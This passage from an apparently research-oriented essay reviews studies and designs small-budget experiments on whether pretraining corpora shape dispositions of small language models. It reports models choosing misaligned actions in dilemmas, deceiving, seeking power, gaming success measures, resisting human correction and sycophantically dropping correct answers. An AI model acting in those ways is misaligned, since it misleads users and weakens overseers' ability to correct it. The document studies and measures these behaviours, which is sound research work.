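When the researchers had a stronger model check the dilemmas' labels for risky actions, it rated only 43% of them clearly correct. They kept only the dilemmas with correct labels, but the order of the models was the same with the others included. At 3 billion parameters, early comments helped most with deception, power-seeking, privacy and gaming a measure of success, but the ordinary model did best on accepting correction from humans.

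At 1.7 billion parameters, all five versions scored between 62.7% and 67.0% on the dilemmas, so their order could easily be due to noise. Decision accuracy on this test would probably be poor at that size, even though the ranking of the same models on the constitution questions was useful.

### More parameters or more text?

The larger model had nearly twice as many parameters, five times as much training text and five times as many comments. The two sizes also used different architectures, and the researchers generated the comments for each size separately. The experiment therefore shows that the effect grew with the whole training budget, which was about eight times larger in GPU hours, but it doesn't show that the effect needs 3 billion parameters.

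Minder and colleagues released checkpoints from pretraining, so someone could test this with fairly little compute by applying the same post-training to the 3-billion-parameter models' checkpoints at 100 billion tokens and comparing them with the finished 1.7-billion-parameter models. A large gap on the dilemmas would suggest that size matters, although the larger models' learning rate would not yet have fallen as it does at the end of a full run.

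Evidence from a single model size shows that some traits need much less training than others. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four traits through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model. For the evil trait, they had the model at each checkpoint continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who was either evil or harmless, for example after Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. They kept the continuations that were coherent and showed the intended trait, then calculated the difference in the model's average internal activity between the two cases. This difference is a direction for the trait, called a persona vector. They used it to steer the model towards evil while it wrote about other situations, and measured how much more evil the text became.

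The effect for evil levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, roughly 0.2% of pretraining. Humour had barely appeared by the end. The researchers suggest that evil is simple and common online, while humour depends on subtler language skills. This is plausible, but the humour result may be partly specific to the model, because the same method produced more humour in Apertus-8B, which is similar in size but was trained on different data.

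Training a 400-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens uses more than three times as much text as OLMo-3-7B had been trained on at its 12-billion-token checkpoint, but only about a fifth of the compute, because the model is much smaller. A small ablation therefore probably has enough text for a model to learn what evil characters are like, but it is unknown whether 400 million parameters are enough.

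Steering with a persona vector shows that a model can express a trait, but it doesn't measure disposition either. In one set of tests, the base model scored only 1.5 out of 100 for evil without steering, and adding the vector raised the score by 11 points. A model must be able to express a trait before a corpus can make that trait more or less common. The method can also miss a trait that is already there, because extracting a vector requires the model to write coherent text.

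### A 4-billion-parameter model at matched doses

Baines and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of model size by giving models of different sizes the same documents. In their trading world, the charter documents steered models with 12 billion parameters or more but had no visible effect on the 4-billion-parameter model. The comparison is fair only where the models received the same amount of text, which is true of the two smaller models at three doses.

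The table shows how often each model followed the charter when doing so cost more. The first figure is for a control model trained on unrelated text, and the second is for the model trained on charter documents.

| Midtraining tokens | 4 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12% → 11% | 21% → 18% | Not tested |
| 5 million | 10% → 11% | 29% → 39% | 40% → 48% |
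| 19 million | Not tested | 18% → 49% | 32% → 46% |
| 50 million | 9% → 12% | 22% → 65% | 26% → 62% |
| 190 million | Not tested | Not tested | 43% → 75% |

At 1 million tokens, the documents didn't steer the 12-billion-parameter model either. At 50 million tokens, the gap was 43 points for that model and 3 for the smaller one, so the difference between the sizes is real unless the runs were very unusual.

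The control models differ only in how much unrelated text they received, so the spread in scores among controls of the same size gives a rough estimate of the noise. The standard deviation was about 5 points at 12 billion parameters and 8 points at 27 billion. This makes the 10-point gap at 5 million tokens unconvincing, along with the 14-point gap for the largest model in the table at 19 million. The claim that models of 12 billion parameters and above can be steered holds clearly only at higher doses.

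The small model can do the task, so inability doesn't explain its result. When all 8,192 training examples followed the charter, it followed the charter in 94% to 96% of the test cases, whatever documents it had seen before.

Baines and colleagues also tested the models before teaching them the task. At 12 billion parameters, the documents had already shifted choices in the expected directions. The model trained on charter documents followed the charter in 38% of cases and chose the cheapest crew in 17%, while the model trained on profit documents followed the charter in 24% and chose the cheapest crew in 37%. The 4-billion-parameter models showed no such pattern. The profit model followed the charter slightly more often than the charter model (16% against 13%), but many of the answers from both were unusable.

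### Sycophancy and personality

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy or honesty. Early findings conflicted on whether it requires a large model, or even post-training. According to the review in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models already agreed with a user's stated opinions. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same in base models with at least 62 billion parameters, and the tendency grew with size. But that year the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the original tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

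Later work instead measures whether a model gives up a correct answer. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) provide the best evidence on size in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 56 models with 0.3 billion to 32 billion parameters. They offered each model a right and a wrong answer and kept only the questions on which it preferred the right one. Then they added a sentence supporting the wrong answer. On average, this changed the answer 17% of the time when the user sounded very unsure, 47% when the user sounded very sure, and 55% when the claim came from an expert. Telling the model only that the user was a professor or a child, without supporting an answer, changed fewer than 1% of answers.

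Each change depends on two quantities. One is the model's initial preference for the truth, measured as a difference in log probability:

truth margin = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The other is the push, which is how far the added sentence lowers this margin. The model changes its answer only if the push is larger than the margin.

In base models, the margin grew with size, and so did the push, slightly. A larger base model can therefore change its answer less often while being more sensitive to what the user says. For example, a small model with a margin of 1 and a push of 1.5 would change its answer, while a large model with a margin of 3 and a push of 2 would not, even though it moved further. In instruction-tuned models, the margin grew faster and the push shrank.

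This also helps explain why studies that only count changed answers have had different results on the effect of model size. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found less sycophancy in larger models. *SyPS* (2026) found no steady trend with size in how strongly models react to social cues. A 70-billion-parameter model reacted least, but models between 7 billion and 14 billion parameters varied widely.

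Sycophancy of this kind is therefore measurable in very small models, at least when they have had as much training as typical public ones. But the result depends on the type of test. Yao and colleagues studied 13 checkpoints of models with 7 billion to 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. Every base model gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable person's. When a user simply objected to an answer afterwards, the base models mostly kept it, while all the post-trained models gave way more often. A small base model that resists objections may therefore do so because it has not been post-trained, rather than because it is small.

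There is much less evidence on personality questionnaires. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) gave several models the same questionnaires 100 times and found that smaller models' scores generally varied more, with some exceptions. On agreeableness, the variance was 9.3 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 1.7 for the much larger DeepSeek model (standard deviations of about 3.0 and 1.3). The small models named in the study have at least 6 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about models below 1 billion.

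Averaging over 100 attempts removes most of this noise, but *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites evidence that personality scores also change with the wording, the order of the questions and the preceding conversation. Tice and colleagues found little difference in Big Five traits at 6.9 billion parameters. The corpora may have had no effect on personality, or the questionnaire may have been too unreliable to show one.

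### Absent, not elicited or hidden by the score

A null result in a small model has at least three possible explanations. The model may not have the trait, the prompt may not bring it out, or the score may not reflect it.

Minder and colleagues' results show how easily a prompt can fail to bring out a trait. Early comments improved the 3-billion-parameter model's score on the dilemmas by only 2.8 points before post-training, but by 18.2 points after it. Someone who tested only the base models would have found almost no effect at either size. The extra benefit of early comments on the dilemmas disappeared when post-training used the same prompts with ordinary replies, which weren't in the voice of the comments.

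The researchers also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited the missing article about a fifth as often as it did after full post-training, while the model with ordinary pretraining never did. So the model with early comments had learned about the articles in pretraining, and post-training on other articles was enough to make it sometimes cite the missing one.

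At 1.7 billion parameters, the same post-training barely changed the scores on the dilemmas. This makes it less likely that the model had the trait but hadn't been trained in a way that elicited it, though a different kind of post-training might still have done so.

A familiar argument about abilities that seem to emerge suddenly as models grow is that the improvement may be steady but look sudden because many tests are all or nothing. Suppose an answer needs ten correct tokens in a row and gets no partial credit. If accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 80%, the score rises only from 0.1% to 11%. If accuracy then rises to 95%, the score jumps to 60%.

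Counting misaligned choices is also all or nothing for each scenario, but averaging over many scenarios smooths the result. Suppose a model leans towards one action or the other in each scenario, and the strength of this leaning follows a normal distribution. A corpus that shifts every leaning by a tenth of a standard deviation raises the misalignment rate by:

- 4 points if the rate starts at 50%;
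- 1.9 points if it starts at 10%;
- 0.3 points if it starts at 1%.

All-or-nothing scoring can miss a change in rare behaviour, but it is quite sensitive when rates are near 50%. The 1.7-billion-parameter models chose the misaligned action in about 65% of the dilemmas, so this scoring is unlikely to have missed a large change in preference.

Weak understanding of the test could still have hidden a difference between the corpora. When the answers were lettered, Minder and colleagues' small post-trained models picked the first option about 95% of the time. Rotating the options cancelled this bias, but scenarios that a model doesn't decide by content still dilute any difference between corpora. The ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model also scored close to chance on the constitution questions, while the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model scored 55%. The smaller model may have found the dilemmas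 nearly as hard to follow as those questions.

The same calculation also works for the charter experiment, where the small model's rates were so low that a real change might not show up in a count. The next table shows the effect of 50 million tokens of charter documents as a shift in leaning, in standard deviations. It includes a version of the experiment in which 2% of the task examples favoured the charter and the rest fitted both principles.

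| Task examples | 4 billion parameters | Shift | 12 billion parameters | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fit both principles | 9% → 12% | 0.2 | 22% → 65% | 1.2 |
| 2% favour the charter | 11% → 26% | 0.6 | 65% → 88% | 0.8 |

In the first row, the large difference between the models remains after the conversion, so low rates don't explain the null result. In the second row, the gap between the two sizes is much smaller. A few examples were enough to reveal an effect of the documents in the 4-billion-parameter model that was barely visible without the examples. That model followed the charter 26% of the time, compared with 11% to 13% for eight other models of the same size that learned the task from the same mixture of examples after different midtraining.

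This is one run, but it suggests the documents did change the small model. "Unaffected at every dose" is too strong a conclusion because it is based on the version in which no example favoured either principle.

### When the result depends on the seed

A trait may also appear in only some training runs of a given model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models many times and tested them on sequences longer than those in training. Scores at a given size often fell into a high group and a low group, depending on the random seed. As size increased, performance could rise smoothly or jump suddenly, and this also depended on the seed.

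These were capability tests, but dispositions may behave similarly. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, three of the 12 models became broadly misaligned with one fine-tuning seed but not the other.

Suppose training on a corpus produces an 18-point effect in 20% of runs with small models and 80% of runs with large ones, and no effect in the rest. If a researcher trains one model of each size on that corpus, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that only the large one shows the effect. That result would wrongly suggest that small models can't have the trait.

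The average effect in the small models would be 3.6 points, but no run would show an effect close to that average. A researcher who trained three models would miss the effect about half the time, and would need to train eight to have at least an 80% chance of seeing it in at least one. The usual power calculation assumes normally distributed scores, so it doesn't apply here, and the researcher would need to look at each run's score as well as the mean.

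## What experiment could answer the question on a small budget?

Several groups have released small models trained on different corpora or with different seeds, so a researcher can begin by testing those. The released models can't show whether the test would detect a change in disposition if a corpus caused one, and that is the main reason to train new models.

### Testing released models

DataDecide is the best place to start. Magnusson and colleagues used about 820,000 H100 hours on its experiments, and Ai2, the research institute that released the models, says anyone can run new benchmarks on them. Ai2's model card, *DataDecide c4 4M*, links to openly licensed models for all 350 combinations of corpus and size, and users choose the seed and training step when they load a model. Ai2 also offers the tokenized text for download, so a researcher could train extra seeds on the same data.

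All three seeds finished at 1 billion parameters, but at smaller sizes the second and third seeds were capped at a quarter of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. Going by the published sizes, the cap cut short only the 750-million-parameter models, whose extra seeds stopped about 58% of the way through. At that size, a researcher should compare all three seeds at the same step. According to the card, the intermediate checkpoints were still uploading after the first release, so a researcher should also check that the necessary ones are available.

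An experiment could estimate seed noise from the PolyPythias models. Van der Wal and colleagues link to all ten seeds at each of five sizes, plus six extra models with 160 million parameters. Three of the extra models differ from the default only in data order, and the other three only in initial weights. Comparing these groups could show whether data order or initial weights affects a disposition score more, though three runs of each kind would give only a rough answer.

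The twenty 1-billion-parameter runs that Heineman and colleagues trained would be very useful. Their paper describes the models as released, but their public dataset is only 85 megabytes and holds evaluation results, not model weights. Researchers would need to confirm that the weights are available before planning around these runs. Another possible source is LAION's *Open-sci-ref 0.01*, a set of models with 0.13 billion to 1.7 billion parameters trained on several open corpora, with all their intermediate checkpoints.

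A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token, compared with six to train on it. Testing all 75 of DataDecide's finished 1-billion-parameter models on 4,000 scenarios in eight prompt formats would therefore take less compute than training one 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens.

### Separating corpora from seeds

The three runs on each corpus give an estimate of seed noise, which the researcher can pool over all 25 corpora. The spread among the 25 average scores also contains some seed noise, so the researcher has to subtract it:

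variance due to corpora = variance of the 25 averages − (seed variance ÷ 3)

Suppose the corpus averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and seed noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. Subtracting the 1.33 that seed noise contributes from the observed variance of 2.25 leaves 0.92 for differences between corpora, a standard deviation of about 1 point. This would be weak evidence that the corpora differ, because 25 identical corpora would produce a spread at least this large about 6% of the time. With this many models, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true standard deviation between corpora of about 0.7 times the seed noise.

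To measure prompt noise, the researcher can calculate each corpus's lead over the average separately for each prompt. If models trained on C4 score 3 points above the average with one prompt layout and 2 points below it with another, C4 has no stable rank. The prompt term in the error formula is the variation in these leads across prompts.

The last step is to calculate decision accuracy for the misalignment rate, using small models to predict how the corpora rank at 1 billion parameters. Noise in the larger models' ranking limits how high this accuracy can go. If the corpora's true effects varied as much as the seed noise, two 1-billion-parameter runs per corpus would rank a pair of corpora the same way only 67% of the time. With three seeds averaged at each size, small and large models would agree on about 77% of pairs, even if model size made no difference. A decision accuracy of 70% could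 therefore be a good result for a disposition test.

PolyPythias provides a way to check the error bars. There are 126 ways to split ten seeds into two groups of five, and in every split both groups were trained on the same corpus. If an analysis finds a significant difference in far more than 5% of the splits, its error bars are too narrow. An analysis that accounted only for the choice of questions, and not for variation between seeds, would probably fail this check.

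If the DataDecide models had nearly identical misalignment rates, the reason could be that ordinary web corpora differ too little in their content about AI, or that models of this size can't show the difference. Distinguishing these explanations would require a new experiment with a known difference in the data.

### Four conditions

The smallest useful version of that experiment has four conditions:

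| Condition | Training text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | Ordinary web text | Baseline and seed noise |
| Corpus B | The text to compare with it | The comparison of interest |
| Positive control | Corpus A with 5% replaced by alignment documents | Can the test detect a known change? |
| Neutral control | Corpus A with the same 5% replaced by other synthetic documents | What does synthetic text do by itself? |

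At least two runs on corpus A must differ only in their seeds, and the other conditions need repeat runs as well.

The neutral documents should come from the same language model as the alignment documents and match them in length and style. They could describe AI systems doing routine work that involves no choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. Without them, a researcher couldn't tell whether the alignment documents changed the model's tendencies or whether any clearly written text about AI would have moved the score, for instance by helping the model follow the scenarios. The gap between the positive and neutral controls measures the effect of the behaviour in the documents, and the gap between the neutral control and corpus A measures the synthetic text's other effects.

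A positive control is most useful if it has already worked at the model size being tested. For toxicity, the studies by Korbak and colleagues and Li and colleagues provide good candidates at 124 million and 1 billion parameters. For misalignment, the large effect of alignment documents was found in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a smaller model might not show it. Each disposition needs its own control, because a toxicity control shows only that the toxicity test works.

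The positive control would use 5 per cent of 3 billion tokens, or 150 million tokens, which is less than half of what OpenAI used from the same published collection. If that much text has a huge effect, it will show that the test can detect huge effects, but not that it can detect a gap of 5 points. A second positive control with a tenth as much text would better show how small an effect the test can detect.

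Before training, the researcher should also write down the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest gap that would change which corpus a developer chooses. Five percentage points is a reasonable choice for a misalignment rate near 45%, since removing nearly all text about AI changed the rate by 14 points on the article questions. The same written plan should specify the prompts, the scoring rule and how to handle failed runs.

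### Does matching the data order help?

Corpus A and its two controls share 95% of their text. A researcher can start one run on each corpus from the same initial weights, keep the shared text in the same order, and put the synthetic documents in the same positions. This matches the runs much more closely than two different web corpora allow.

Training runs can be exactly repeatable. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained a small model twice on the same data, on different machines more than a month apart, and the weights were identical to the last bit. But in one developer's logs, *rig logs*, the same seed and data gave different results on 8 chips and on 16. The final losses differed by 0.004 to 0.023 nats (a unit of prediction error), about as much as when the seed changed. The only cause the developer found was that the chips added numbers in a different order,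 which changes the rounding.

Judging from these logs, which come from only one person, matching may remove little noise. If rounding errors can grow into a difference as large as a change of seed, replacing 5% of the text probably can too. Matching the order is still worth doing because it costs nothing, and every run should use the same number of chips. But the researcher shouldn't assume that matching will make the error bars smaller.

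### Starting from a shared checkpoint

A design that uses less compute is to train one model on corpus A for most of the run, then continue training copies of it on each condition's text. Training four conditions from scratch, with five runs each and 3 billion tokens per run, takes 60 billion tokens. If all the runs share their first 2.4 billion tokens, the total falls to 14.4 billion, or 24% of that.

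This removes the noise from initial weights and early data order, but it also hides how much the result depends on the model that the copies started from. Let C be the standard deviation between copies that continue on the same text in different orders, and let G be how much the true gap between two conditions varies from one starting checkpoint to another. With R copies per condition from a single checkpoint:

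variance of the gap = 2C² ÷ R + G²

More copies reduce the first term and leave the second unchanged. If C is 1 point, G is 1.5 points and R is five, the standard error calculated from the copies alone is 0.6 points, while the real one is 1.6. Using five starting checkpoints, each with one copy per condition, is better because it lowers the standard error to 0.9 points. This takes 24 billion tokens, 40% of what separate runs would need. Sellam and colleagues did something similar when they continued training 25 different BERT models on text with swapped pronouns.

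The experiment can start from released models. PolyPythias provides ten different starting points at 410 million parameters, along with the shuffled training data. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* has frequent checkpoints from early in the training of a 1-billion-parameter model. Starting from these would let most of training differ between conditions, but they all come from the same run. To estimate C, a researcher could test three 1-billion-parameter models that Ai2 trained from a single OLMo 2 checkpoint, each on about 50 billion tokens in a different order.

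However, this design changes the question, because it measures how a corpus affects a partly trained model, and Tice and colleagues found much larger effects from documents added late. To compare whole corpora, I would use shared checkpoints to debug the test and the positive control, and separate runs for the final result.

### What a budget buys

The usual estimate of training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

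Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The same compute could train about 44 models with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, at 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per model.

Heineman and colleagues used 23,000 GPU hours for twenty runs of roughly 100 billion tokens each, or about 1,150 GPU hours per run. At the same efficiency, the 20-billion-token run would take about 200 GPU hours and the smallest run about 4.5, although training small models often uses chips less efficiently.

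The next table divides the budget for eight 1-billion-parameter runs among the four conditions. It assumes four prompts, 4,000 independent scenarios and seed noise of 2 points at every model size. Prompt and scenario noise are the same as in the earlier power calculations.

| Parameters | Tokens per run | Runs per condition | Standard error of a gap | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
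| 150 million | 3 billion | 88 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 400 million | 8 billion | 12 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2 | 2.4 | 6.6 |

The figure for 1 billion parameters is optimistic, because two runs per condition give a poor estimate of seed noise. The figures for 88 runs and 12 runs differ by only half a point. After about five runs per condition, prompts and scenarios contribute more error than seeds do, so more runs barely reduce the total error.

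The table also shows that the 150-million-parameter design beats the 1-billion-parameter one as long as the gap is at least 55% as large in the smaller model. It beats the 400-million-parameter design only if the gap is at least 87% as large. Small models' answers often depend on the content of only a few scenarios, which shrinks every gap, so 400 million parameters may well be the best choice for this budget.

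The positive control can help the researcher decide whether to run more seeds. If the control works but the interval for corpora A and B is still too wide, and most of the error comes from differences between runs, the researcher should run more seeds. If the control has almost no effect and its interval is already narrow, more seeds won't help, but a larger model or a larger dose of documents might.

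A sensible plan is therefore to start at 150 million parameters and move up only if the control fails. Five runs in each of the four conditions would take about 90 H100 hours at 150 million parameters, 640 at 400 million and 4,000 at 1 billion. At the rental price that Tice and colleagues assumed, those hours would cost about $160, $1,100 and $7,000. All three stages together would cost less than a quarter as much as one of their runs.

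### Can the learning rate reverse the result?

More seeds can't correct a bias that affects every run. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* found such a bias when it compared the DCLM dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version. Models with 125 million parameters predicted text better and scored higher on benchmarks when trained on DCLM at one learning rate, but the stricter version was better at a slightly higher rate. Both rates were ordinary choices, and each comparison used three seeds.

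The explanation starts with a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the improvement on a validation text is roughly:

improvement ≈ η × alignment − (η² ÷ 2) × curvature

Alignment measures how well a step that helps on the training text also helps on the validation text. Curvature measures how much the step overshoots. Suppose corpus A has an alignment of 10 and a curvature of 12, and corpus B has an alignment of 9 and a curvature of 6, in arbitrary units. At a learning rate of 0.1, A improves by 0.94 and B by 0.87. At 0.5, A improves by 3.5 and B by 3.75, so B is better.

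When the learning rate is very small, the curvature term almost disappears, so the paper recommends rates of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than usual. It tests this with more than 20,000 training runs on 23 corpora, tuning the larger models' settings separately for each corpus, as a developer would for a real product. At standard rates, choosing a corpus from the small models' top few could raise the large model's validation loss by more than 0.25. The paper also proves that small rates preserve the ranking in a simplified type of network, but this doesn't guarantee the same for language models.

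The same criticism applies to DataDecide, which used one learning rate per model size for every corpus. Its 80% decision accuracy measures how well small models predict larger ones trained by the same formula, and that accuracy might be lower if developers tuned each large model to its corpus.

I doubt very small learning rates would suit disposition tests. They work for prediction error because even a barely trained model shows which training text resembles the validation text. A misalignment test needs a model that can follow a scenario, and a model trained at a hundredth of the usual rate may not learn enough to do that. The paper measured only prediction error and capability benchmarks, so its results don't settle this.

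A more practical precaution is to split the seeds between two ordinary learning rates, for example three runs per condition at one rate and three at half that rate. If the models trained on corpus A look more misaligned at both rates, the learning rate is less likely to explain the difference. If the ranking reverses and both gaps are well outside the noise, the ranking depends on the training settings, and averaging the two gaps would hide that.

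### How to read each outcome

The researcher should check the controls before comparing the corpora. The positive control passes if its gap from the neutral control goes in the expected direction and the 95% interval excludes zero. If the smallest effect of interest is 5 points, the weaker dose should also pass, ideally with a gap not much above 5 points.

If the control passes, the experiment has detected a difference between corpora A and B if the 95% interval for that difference excludes zero. It has ruled out a gap of 5 points or more if the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and +5. Statisticians use a 90% interval for this second check because it tests each direction at the 5% level.

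| Positive control | Gap between A and B | 95% interval | 90% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 7 | 3.5 to 10.5 | 4.0 to 10.0 | Difference detected |
| Passed | 1 | −2.5 to 4.5 | −2.0 to 4.0 | Gap of 5 points or more ruled out |
| Passed | 3 | −0.5 to 6.5 | 0.0 to 6.0 | Undecided, so more data needed |
| Failed | 1 | −2.5 to 4.5 | −2.0 to 4.0 | Uninformative |

The second and fourth rows have identical results for the corpora. If the control works, a small gap is evidence that the corpora have similar effects on this disposition in models of this size. If the control fails, a small gap may only mean that the models couldn't follow the test. A large gap with a failed control is also hard to interpret, because it could come from a preference for one answer format or from a difference in how well the models understand the scenarios.

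A difference can also be detectable but too small to matter. If the gap is 2 points with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 3.5, the corpora differ, but by too little to change the developer's choice.

With five runs per condition and the noise assumed above, an experiment on two corpora with identical effects has about a 74% chance of ruling out a 5-point gap. With 12 runs, the chance is about 90%. If the result is undecided, the researcher can add runs, but should set the number of extra rounds in advance and use wider intervals to account for them. A researcher who kept adding runs until the interval excluded zero would eventually find a difference between almost any two corpora.
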